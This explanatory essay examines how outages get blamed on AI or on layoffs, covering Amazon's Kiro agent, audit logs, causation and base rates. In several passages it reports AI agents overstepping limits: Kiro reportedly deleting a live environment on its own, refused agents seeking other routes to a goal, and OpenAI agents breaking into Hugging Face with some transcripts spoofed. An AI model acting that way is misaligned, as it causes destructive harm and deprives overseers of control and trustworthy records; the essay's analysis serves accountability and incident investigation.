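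That does not explain why the email reportedly mentioned AI-assisted changes and senior engineers. Treadwell may have announced a plan that Amazon then dropped or broadened, or the newspaper may have mistaken a proposal for a decision. Without the full text of the email, the safest conclusion is that Amazon introduced stricter approvals for critical systems and that a separate rule for AI-assisted work is unconfirmed.

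### Whether almost every outage is now AI-related

A drawback of counting any use of an AI tool as AI involvement is that nearly every outage at a large software company will soon qualify. Alphabet's chief financial officer told investors in February 2026 that agents write about half of the company's code (The Stack, *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*). Amazon's engineering leaders wrote in a memo to the company's engineers that they expect AI "will be at the center of software engineering practice" (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a product in which AI agents wrote every line of code. Any bug in that product's original code is therefore in AI-written code, just as every bug in older software was in code that people wrote.

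This drawback also makes Amazon's phrase "in any way" hard to take literally. Amazon has reportedly pushed its developers to use AI coding tools, so it would be surprising if nobody behind the other March outages had used one at any stage. Amazon probably meant that AI played no relevant part in those outages. That standard is reasonable, but applying it requires a judgment about relevance that outsiders cannot check.

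Counting only AI-written code, or only actions by agents, would avoid the problem but leave out outages in which an engineer followed a tool's wrong answer. That engineer can do as much damage as an agent acting on the same answer, and a company that didn't count such cases would miss a reason to correct the tool's sources. It is better to keep the broad category and always name the kind of involvement, because each kind calls for a different remedy. Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do and careful review catches faulty code, but neither would have corrected the outdated wiki.

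As AI use spreads, a count of AI-related outages also becomes weaker evidence that AI is at fault. Suppose that AI writes half of a company's changes and that faulty changes cause 40 outages in a year. If AI-written changes fail exactly as often as the others, about 20 of those outages will involve AI-written code. A headline about "20 AI-related outages" would be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that AI-written changes are less reliable. If the number were 32, AI-written changes would be failing four times as often as the rest, and the company would have to ask whether AI was worse at the work or had been given riskier changes.

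Amazon said in February that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*. When The Register, a technology news site, asked in March whether Amazon still maintained this, the company stood by its statement but provided no data that others could use to test it, according to the extract in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. To support the claim, Amazon would need to publish how many of its changes involved AI, in which way, and how often each kind failed. Even sound figures would describe AI tools in general and could not show whether AI contributed to the outage of 2 March.

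## The evidence that shows who acted

To find out who deleted a particular database, an investigator needs records of that incident rather than statistics about AI tools: the task as the operator typed it, the agent's record of the commands it ran, the approval prompts and the answers to them, the permissions of the role the agent used, and the cloud provider's activity log. When an agent works with its operator's role, the investigator usually cannot tell from the activity log which of them acted, even though the log looks like the most objective of these records.

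### What each record can show

The task shows whether the operator asked for a deletion or the agent decided on it, and the standing instructions show whether anyone had told the agent not to change production.

An investigator can't infer from a deletion that someone requested it. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that an agent instructed to upgrade a database may treat deleting it as a valid step, even without malicious input. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, which summarises the interview in French, adds that an agent refused without an explanation tries to reach the same goal by other means. So the refused commands are worth reading as well as the ones that ran.

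If the deletion appears in the agent's session record, the agent probably sent it. The prompts and answers show whether the operator allowed it, either directly or by earlier trusting commands of that kind. The role's policies show why AWS carried out the request, and older versions of them show how long the role had such broad permissions.

Each entry in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, identifies the credentials used to make a request, the service that received it, the action and the region, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

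### A deletion with the engineer's role

Suppose Maria, the engineer at the online shop, starts the agent on her laptop. The agent uses her shop-maintainer role, and at 14:02 AWS deletes the order database. The CloudTrail entry contains the time, the deletion, the role and the session name "maria", which is a label attached when someone takes on a role.

This entry has three possible explanations. Maria may have typed the command herself, the agent may have run it after she said yes to a prompt, or the agent may have run it without asking. In each case AWS receives the same request with the same credentials.

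Some details in the entry could mislead an investigator. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, an entry can show that the user authenticated with a second device, such as a phone. This doesn't prove that Maria was at the keyboard, because she may have signed in hours earlier and the agent is using the credentials from that sign-in. Wiz's *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* (2025) says that newer AWS software also records how a program obtained its credentials, but Maria and her agent obtained theirs in the same way, so this record can't distinguish between them.

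If the agent had worked through one of the connecting servers that AWS manages, the log entry would include that server's name. However, AWS classes such requests as "data events", which CloudTrail records only if the customer has switched on logging for them. A missing server name also doesn't rule out an agent, because an agent's shell commands never pass through the server. In a guide to how companies mature in their use of agents, AWS puts this kind of arrangement at the lowest level, where people and agents share some roles and audit trails do not clearly separate their actions.

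The investigator therefore has to compare CloudTrail with the agent's own record. If both contain a deletion of the same database at the same second, the agent almost certainly sent it. If the agent's record is complete and contains no deletion, the command is more likely to have come from Maria or another program that uses the role.

That comparison is only as reliable as the agent's record, which may be stored on Maria's laptop, where she or the agent could alter or lose it. In July 2026, for example, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside investigators later read transcripts of what the agents had done. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. A company that wants its records to count as evidence should copy them, as the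 agent works, to a place that neither the agent nor the operator can change.

### The same deletion with a separate identity

Now suppose the shop has given the agent its own role, shop-agent. Whenever a session starts, the shop's system passes Maria's name as the "source identity", an AWS field for the original user behind a role. An administrator can require the field, and it then appears in the log entry for each action in that session. After the same deletion, the log shows the role shop-agent and the source identity "maria".

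| Question | CloudTrail, with Maria's role | CloudTrail, with the agent's own role | Other record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did AWS delete, and when? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Did Maria or the agent send the request? | No | Yes, if only the agent can use its role | Agent's record of commands |
| Who started the agent? | No | Yes, through the source identity | Agent's record of commands |
| What did Maria ask for? | No | No | Task and standing instructions |
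| Did she approve the deletion? | No | No | Prompts and answers |
| Why did the role permit it? | No | No | Current and older policies |

The condition in the second row is easy to overlook. CloudTrail records whose credentials signed a request, so it identifies the actor only if the shop has kept Maria's credentials and the agent's separate. If Maria's own credentials are still on the laptop, the agent can use them from its shell, and the entry will look the same as before. If Maria can take on shop-agent, she could delete the database by hand and the log would name shop-agent.

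Amazon appears to do something similar internally. According to Clubic, each agent it deploys for its own staff gets its own identifier, and the logs record the agent's actions under that identifier instead of the employee's. If Kiro had one in December 2025, Amazon could quickly establish whether the agent or the engineer sent the request that took down Cost Explorer. This is consistent with the Financial Times' sources, who said that Kiro had the operator's permissions, because an agent can have its own identifier and the same permissions as its operator.

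AWS now sells customers a product based on the same idea. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that IAM for Agents, launched at AWS's re:Invent 2026 conference, gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. AWS is also previewing a way to tell apart agents that share a role. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that the preview supports two of AWS's hosting services, so it would not help identify an agent running on Maria's laptop.

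Limiting an agent's permissions does not ensure that its actions can be traced to it. In an essay of 23 November 2026, AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote, "At most, an agent should inherit the permissions of the human operating it", and added that many agents should have far fewer. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes the passage. Following this rule limits the damage an agent can do, but if the agent uses Maria's role, nobody can tell from the log who acted. Advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more relevant to evidence. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) reports that the centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to keep records of what the agents do.

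Identifying an agent, even perfectly, doesn't show whether it had authority for what it did. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is developing a protocol called Web Bot Auth. Biometric Update notes that a website can use it to verify which company provides an agent, but not whether the agent's user authorised a particular action. AWS describes a digital token that identifies both the agent and the user it works for, though customers have to build this themselves. Such a token would connect Maria to the agent more firmly, but it wouldn't show that she wanted the database deleted.

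### Asking the agent why it did it

After an accident, many operators will ask the agent why it acted as it did. The answer is often fluent and apologetic, but it is weak evidence. When Maria types "Why did you delete the database?", the harness adds her question to the text of the session and sends it all to the model, which produces a plausible continuation. The model works from the same record that an investigator could read and has no separate memory of how it arrived at the command, so it may describe a motive that played no part.

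The wording of a question can also shape the answer. "Why did you ignore the rule about production?" assumes that there was a rule and that the agent ignored it, and a model may well answer as if both were true. In a new session without the earlier text, the model may still give an explanation, with nothing to base it on.

Reasoning that the model wrote before the command is better evidence, because the model generated the command from text that included this reasoning. If the agent wrote "this looks like a test copy, so I can rebuild it" and then deleted the database, the investigator has a likely but perhaps incomplete explanation. A good way to check it is to run the same model on the same text many times in an isolated copy of the system. If the model deletes the database in eight runs out of ten, but in none once a label marks the database as live, the missing label probably made a difference.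 Few operators could run this test without the toolmaker's help, since they may no longer have access to the exact version of the model.

### Automatic failure attribution

Logs of long sessions are slow to read, so researchers have tried using language models to read them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models logs of failed tasks from systems in which several AI agents work together. The models had to identify the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which the decisive error occurred.

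They tested three ways of doing this. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the complete log and gives its answer. In the step-by-step method, it checks one step at a time until it finds a mistake. In the halving method, it decides whether the mistake is in the upper or lower half of the log, then repeats the process with that half.

Each method has a weakness. A model that reads the whole log at once may miss one bad line among thousands. A model that goes step by step has to judge each step before it sees the consequences, so it may stop at a harmless slip and never reach the error that caused the failure. Repeatedly halving the log is quick, since ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 steps, but one wrong choice discards the half that contains the error. If the model chose correctly nine times out of ten, it would get all ten rounds right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10).

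The larger difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues look for the culprit among several agents, with the stated aim of helping people improve such systems. In Maria's case there is only one agent, and the dispute is over whether the fault lay with it, with her instructions or with whoever gave the role its permissions, so a tool that can only choose among agents cannot identify an administrator as the one at fault. Such methods could still help an investigator decide which part of a long session to read first, as long as a person then reads it.

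### Company statements and anonymous employees

When the records stay private, outsiders must rely on people who have seen or heard about them. In the Kiro case, Amazon was the engineer's employer, the toolmaker and the cloud provider, so it controlled whatever records survived. It knew more than anyone else and had the most to lose. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls, customers should consider independent assurance that the controls work. The same reasoning supports independent checks of that provider's account of a failure.

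Readers can judge each statement in such an account by whether it helps or harms the company. Amazon gained nothing by admitting that AI tools were involved, so there is little reason to doubt that admission. Its "not AI" claim protects a product it sells, so that claim needs support from records. The admission about the engineer's role is harder to classify because it embarrasses a company that sells access controls but also shifts attention from Kiro to one employee.

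The newspaper's four sources may have had a grievance, and people who speak anonymously face few consequences for exaggerating. But staff who talk to reporters without permission risk their jobs, and journalists normally know who their sources are and can judge whether they were in a position to know what happened. The most specific claim, that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, was the riskiest to invent, because Amazon could have disproved it by publishing the task and Kiro's session record, if the company had kept them.

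How the four people knew what happened matters more than how many they were. Someone who watched the session is a much stronger source than someone who heard about it secondhand. Even if all four relied on Amazon's unpublished internal review, that would be a good source, since Amazon's own engineers would have written it from the records. A newspaper can often explain how its sources knew without identifying them, for example by writing that two of the four had read the review. Amazon could publish the task and the relevant part of the session record with the engineer's name removed.

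### An outside investigation

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. noze reports that they were not paid. They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research's report of the same title (2026).

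The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is more than Amazon offered about Kiro, because readers learn that the company could remove material and have the investigators' word on how much that mattered, though they cannot see what was removed. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislation might have to compel companies to accept this after severe incidents.

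The criticism is partly fair, because investigators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the company decides which incidents they see. But findings signed by three outsiders who have read the transcripts are much better evidence than a press statement.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning developed and whether the agent tried to deceive people. They would then trace the behaviour to its causes in training. METR concedes that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could supply the basic facts sooner. A narrow inquiry would probably be enough for the Cost Explorer outage, since the central dispute concerns one agent,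 one role and perhaps one command. An outsider with access to the session record, the role's policies and the CloudTrail entries might need only a few days to find out who or what sent the deletion, and whether anyone had approved it.

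## Outages blamed on AI or layoffs without proof

When a company keeps its records private, outsiders often explain an outage by what they already know about the company. Speculative attribution means asserting a cause based on timing, a company's known use of AI or its recent job cuts, without evidence linking that cause to the failure. The Financial Times' sources on Kiro were anonymous, but they described what one agent had done to one system. Much of the commentary on a run of American outages in November 2026 gave no such detail. A speculative claim can still be true. To test one, an investigator has to find out how the system failed, then ask where AI or missing staff could have made a difference.

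### The AWS outage of October 2025

A large AWS outage began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, when programs in the Northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's detailed *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines.

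That software has two parts. A Planner regularly draws up a new plan, which lists the machines that DynamoDB's name should lead to. Several copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently, so that one can fail without stopping the others. On 19 October, two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in place, then ran into unusually long delays.
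2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor installed one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally installed its own plan, by now badly out of date, over the newer one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that the first had just installed.

The deletion left DynamoDB's name without an address and the software unable to install another plan, so engineers had to fix the problem by hand. Programmers call this kind of flaw a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes first.

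The engineers traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and restored the entries less than two hours later. Most of the outage came afterwards. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, tried to re-register them all and fell so far behind that it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. AWS says the event ended about 14 and a half hours after it started, but its staff did not finish restoring some customers' clusters in Redshift, a data analysis service, until early on 21 October.

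ThousandEyes, a firm that monitors internet services from outside, also describes a DNS race condition in its *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). Outside measurements can show that a domain name has stopped working, but not which program deleted its addresses, so the firm probably relied on AWS for that detail.

AWS does not mention AI in its account. It calls the DNS software "automated", but automation is much older than language models, and the Planner and Enactors appear to follow fixed rules. The account doesn't rule out AI-written code either, because AWS does not disclose who or what wrote the faulty check. AWS calls the defect "latent", meaning it existed before the outage, but does not say for how long. To find out whether AI was involved, someone would need to know when the faulty lines were written and have a record of how an engineer produced them.

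AWS does not discuss staffing either. Job cuts could have contributed if they left nobody who would have noticed the flaw, or if they slowed the repair. Only a comparison with similar faults before the cuts would show whether fifty minutes was slow for the diagnosis. The missing procedure is more suggestive, since engineers without instructions have to rely on experience. It shows that experienced staff would have been useful, but doesn't show that any had left.

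People who lose their jobs after an outage cannot have caused it by leaving. If they left before it, the timing alone does not prove that their absence mattered. That requires evidence of what they would have done differently.

### Five stated causes in November 2026

The November outages began on Thursday 12 November, when Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide for almost 24 hours. In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online, its email service. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting program had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the gateways would have coped with all three without the defect.

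As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) adds that the defect came from a change Microsoft began rolling out in July. Load tests missed it because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores. This is Microsoft's account of its own outage, but it is unusually complete because it explains both why the servers failed that day and why they had worked for the previous three months.

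On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for about four and a half hours. Its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician had failed to install the router in October and tried again on 13 November, not knowing that the fibre-optic line had a fault. The technician "ultimately forced it through", which flooded the network with messages, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

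L3Harris explains the same flood differently. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that, the day before Bedford testified, the company blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, instead concluded that L3Harris had put routers in the wrong part of the network with a certain broadcasting feature switched on, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. The maker of the new routers says they worked as L3Harris had configured them.

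Each company places the fault elsewhere, the FAA's analysis is still preliminary, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. In all of these accounts, however, the new routers triggered a flood of messages. That is enough to test claims about AI, but not to determine who should have prevented the flood.

The other three organisations disclosed much less. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems" for its banking delays on 16 November. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, looked for more details and found none. Apple blamed an unspecified internal update for its outage the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose classified internal network failed the same day, referred to "scheduled routine maintenance".

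| Organisation | Stated cause | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hidden Windows defect, exposed by three ordinary conditions | Detailed final report, written by the company (Microsoft) |
| FAA | Improper configuration and installation of a router | Flood agreed; blame disputed; analysis preliminary (FedScoop; The Wall Street Journal) |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | Company's word, without details (Hochstein) |
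| Apple | Internal update | Company's word, without details (Los Angeles Times) |
| NSA | Routine maintenance | Short statement; a senior official gave a more specific cause (Los Angeles Times) |

### The theory that AI overwhelmed the systems

On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that AI might be behind the outages. His source was a contact in the technology industry, "one guy that's very smart with tech", whom he would not name. The contact suggested that programs which write code and repair themselves can set off further changes elsewhere until older systems can no longer keep up. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) notes that Mullin identified no such program and did not show that one had caused any of the outages.

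Mullin had spoken to the contact about three hours before the interview. Nothing he repeated suggests that the contact had seen any affected organisation's records, so his remarks add a possible mechanism but no evidence that it caused the incidents. In the same interview, he said that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of his own department, considered the incidents "all individually unrelated". When he said he was 98 percent certain, he meant that there had been no cyberattack, not that the AI theory was correct.

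Microsoft and the FAA both denied that AI was the cause. Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026) quotes Microsoft's Charles Lamanna as writing that the outage was not "an issue caused by AI tooling". IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) describes the denial as being about AI agents, while IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes a broader denial, "not related to cyber or AI".

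These denials differ in scope. Even if no agent acted on 12 November, an AI assistant could have helped an engineer write the faulty change in July. The broadest denial, taken literally, would rule that out too, but Microsoft issued it before publishing an account of the defect. According to El Cronista, in its final report Microsoft also ruled out the use of AI tools. Microsoft sells AI tools and has an interest in clearing them, but nobody has produced evidence against its denial.

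Bedford issued the FAA's denial on 14 November, saying there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Investigators were still trying to identify the defective equipment, so he could only report that nobody had found such evidence yet. The later accounts make his statement more convincing because they say the flood started while a technician was working on a router. Duffy has also said that SMART, an AI tool that the FAA uses, played no role. The Wall Street Journal reports that a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic in a similar way in 2009, before AI coding agents existed.

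### Whether so many outages could be a coincidence

Some people inferred a common cause from the number of outages alone. Senator Josh Hawley said that if the outages were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", as Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared factor, "such as AI".

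The number of outages is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* reviews a list of 13 supposed outages. The organisations concerned had confirmed nine. The other four came from user reports on Downdetector, and two of the companies involved, Bank of America and U.S. Bank, said their systems were running normally. After the first few failures, reporters and customers were looking for more, so faults that would normally have gone unnoticed made the news. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026), whose list goes back to 20 October, suggests that the failures may not have come "at once".

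Even with a reliable count, nobody can tell how surprising nine outages in a week are without knowing the usual weekly average, which Marlin's quoted remark does not include. Suppose that newsworthy outages happen independently, at an average of four a week. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such events, then gives about a 2 percent chance of nine or more in any given week, so such a week would happen about once a year. If the average were one a week, the chance would be roughly one in 900,000, and Marlin would be right to look for a shared cause.

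A shared cause could be a supplier, a piece of software or a season in which many companies make changes, rather than AI. Finding one would require comparing the records of several organisations, but Hanson reports that no federal agency has published a joint examination. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body that reviewed major cyber incidents, has had no members since January 2025. Even with members, it might not have reviewed these outages, since none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage.

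### The case for blaming job cuts

Job cuts became another popular explanation. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blames executives who cut staff and rely on language models to write code. The Financial Express' *America’s week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours* says only that people "can't help but notice" that the outages followed layoffs in several industries.

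Microsoft's October buyout offer cannot have caused the defect behind its outage, because the defect had been in place since July. Stevenson (2026), in *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce*, reports that the company had offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees less than three weeks before the outage, but the article does not give the number who had accepted or left. At most, departures after the offer could have slowed the repair.

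Microsoft announced about 4,800 job cuts in July, the month the faulty change began to roll out, according to *Pemangkasan Pegawai di Microsoft, FAA, dan Apple Terkait Gangguan Teknologi AS 2026* (2026), from the Indonesian news aggregator HeadTopics. Someone who blames layoffs for the outage could therefore point to July instead of the October offer. This is a weakness of arguments from timing, because a company that repeatedly cuts jobs will nearly always have done so shortly before something went wrong. Neither date shows that anyone who left had worked on the gateways or their tests.

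HeadTopics also lists cuts at the other organisations, but most have no obvious connection to the failures. JPMorgan Chase dismissed 244 people in June as it closed a call centre in Texas, but call centre staff would not normally maintain payment systems. Apple cut just over 200 jobs, but outsiders cannot link those cuts to the failed update without knowing which update it was. The FAA dismissed 352 people in February 2025, but the technician in Arkansas worked for a contractor, L3Harris, so the FAA's cuts could have contributed only indirectly, for example by weakening its supervision of the contractor. HeadTopics acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that layoffs caused these outages.

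The most concrete staffing question concerns L3Harris. The Wall Street Journal reports that the FAA is pressing the company on whether staffing levels and qualifications at its network operations centre in Florida made the problem harder to solve that day. Cisco separately concluded that L3Harris was slow to detect the instability, which prolonged the disruption. L3Harris says the centre is fully staffed around the clock. Investigators can check this against shift rosters, training records and alarm times. If too few qualified people were on duty, staffing would be a contributing factor, but investigators would still have to find out whether job cuts caused the shortage.

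HeadTopics quotes Liz Fong-Jones as calling people's experience with complex systems the last layer of defence. She may well be right that job cuts make outages more likely in general, but that would not show that they caused a particular outage.

### Rushed patches for flaws found by AI

A competing explanation has better evidence for at least one of the outages. AI systems have become good at finding security flaws, so organisations have far more patches to install and less time to test them, and some patches break things. In this account, AI led to the changes but did not necessarily write or install them.

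The NSA outage is the strongest case. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. On 21 October, the FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations to patch affected systems immediately or take them offline. On the day of the outage, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up after patching, and that this "is what has happened at the NSA today". Several unnamed sources told CBS News the same.

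Clayton spoke on the record and was in a position to know, so his explanation deserves more weight than Mullin's. His explanation seems to conflict with the NSA's phrase "scheduled routine maintenance", but both can be true if staff installed the urgent patches during maintenance that was already scheduled.

The evidence about the banks is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Washington Sun report based on three people familiar with private conversations. They said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed rushed patches when speaking to members of Congress. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not verified their account. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked botched patches to the NSA failure and "banking outages", according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). The spokesperson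 may have been repeating what the executives had told Congress, in which case the two reports are not independent.

A bad patch could have caused JPMorgan Chase's "software bug", but the bank has not said that one did. Forlini counts Bank of America and Wells Fargo among the banks that had outages, but Bank of America denied having one. An explanation that covers all three banks may therefore include an outage that did not happen.

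Patching is a poor explanation for the two outages with detailed accounts, although Clayton attributed the disruptions in general to patching on a "much larger scale" than before, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. Microsoft's defect did come from a fix, as IBTimes Australia notes, but the company began installing it in July, about three months before the urgent warnings about PHP. Microsoft has linked the problem to a network capacity upgrade, and none of its published statements describes the change as a rushed security patch. The FAA's trouble began with a new router.

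Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more careful and blamed a "deluge of patches" for "some" of the outages, without naming them. Hochstein concluded on 18 November that only the NSA outage had been explicitly reported to involve patching work. The findings published since then on the Microsoft and FAA outages give no reason to link either to patching.

The explanation is still a plausible reason why outages might become more common. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to figures from The Wall Street Journal that Stanciuc cites. If each fix had the same one in 10,000 chance of breaking a particular company's system, the chance that a monthly update breaks something there would rise from 1.7 percent to 13 percent. Less time for testing would raise it further.

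Even if a rushed patch causes an outage, the people who installed it may have made the right decision. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. Judging their decision requires knowing how dangerous the flaw was and whether they had time to test the patch.

### How to tell whether AI adds risk

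People who blame AI for an outage because the company is known to use it also ignore the base rate, which is the share of all changes made with AI. If engineers at a hypothetical company use AI for 700 of their 1,000 changes a month, about 70 percent of its outages will follow AI-assisted changes even if AI adds no risk. That the latest outage followed an AI-assisted change is therefore almost no evidence that AI caused it.

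The same arithmetic applies to layoffs. If eight out of ten large organisations have recently cut jobs, about eight out of ten outages will happen at those organisations, even if the cuts have no effect on outages. The chance that four organisations picked at random had all made cuts would be about 41 percent (0.8^4), so it would not be surprising that Microsoft, the FAA, Apple and JPMorgan Chase had all done so.

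To find out whether AI adds risk, a company has to compare failure rates, that is, the share of AI-assisted changes that cause outages and the share of other changes that do. Even this comparison can mislead if engineers use AI for different kinds of work. Suppose that the company's engineers mostly use AI for routine changes and make the risky ones themselves:

| Kind of change | Outages with AI | Outages without AI |
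|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6 in 600 (1%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |
| Risky | 10 in 100 (10%) | 20 in 200 (10%) |
| All | 16 in 700 (2.3%) | 21 in 300 (7%) |

AI makes no difference to the failure rate within each kind of change, but the bottom row makes AI-assisted changes look three times as safe because engineers gave AI more of the low-risk work. If they had given it more of the risky work, AI would look dangerous. A fair comparison needs similar changes that went through similar checks. The most reliable method would be to choose randomly which of a set of similar tasks engineers may use AI for, then count the failures in each group. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 1,100 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 4 percent. A large software company could collect that many without much difficulty.

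The company should also watch the total number of outages, which can rise even if AI-assisted changes are no more likely to fail than others. If AI lets its engineers make 1,500 changes a month instead of 1,000, and 2 percent cause an outage either way, customers will see 30 outages a month instead of 20.

Amazon's February statement about mistakes and AI tools included no such failure rates. Neither did the public explanations of the November outages, so they cannot show whether AI-assisted work is generally more dangerous or just as safe.

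## "User error, not AI" and the choice of one cause among several

Failure rates could show whether AI tools add risk across thousands of changes, but Amazon's reply about Kiro concerned a single outage, and it named a cause. Combined with the account of the newspaper's sources, the argument runs as follows:

1. Kiro could delete the environment only because the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.
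2. With the same role, any other tool could have done the same, and so could a person typing commands by hand.
3. The cause was therefore the access setting, not AI.

The first two statements may both be true. The third does not follow from them, because an outage can have several causes. If the broad role was one cause, the agent's choice could still be another.

### Three necessary conditions

To test for a cause, lawyers often use the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without it. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré explains the test in the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Something is causally relevant if the harm would not have happened without it, and probably not a cause if the harm would have happened anyway.

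The reports about Kiro supply three conditions to test:

- A: the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment.
- P: the role permitted the deletion.
- R: no second person reviewed the deletion before it took effect.

On this account, the outage needed all three:

outage = A and P and R

The outage required all three conditions. If Kiro had corrected a single setting instead, the environment would have survived. If the role had lacked the permission, AWS would have refused the request, although Kiro might then have looked for another way to rebuild the environment. A second person would probably have refused to approve the deletion of a live environment, but a hurried reviewer might have agreed to it, so the missing review is the condition least certain to have been necessary.

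The broad role therefore passes the test, as Amazon's argument requires, but the agent's choice passes it too. English and American courts also do not require a single cause. According to the encyclopedia's current entry, also called *Causation in the Law*, a person whose act was necessary for a harm is commonly liable even if other necessary factors contributed.

If Amazon could show that the engineer would otherwise have deleted the environment by hand, Kiro would not count as a cause of the outage under the but-for test. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) describes a case in which this test gives the wrong answer. Assassin poisons Victim's drink while Backup stands ready to poison it if Assassin does not. Victim would have died even without Assassin, yet Assassin caused the death and Backup did not. Likewise, if an engineer had been ready to delete the environment, the service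 would have failed with or without Kiro, but Kiro's deletion would still have caused the outage.

### Why people pick out one cause

John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that nobody has a right to call only one of them the cause. People often do this anyway, as when they say that a spark caused a fire and leave out the oxygen.

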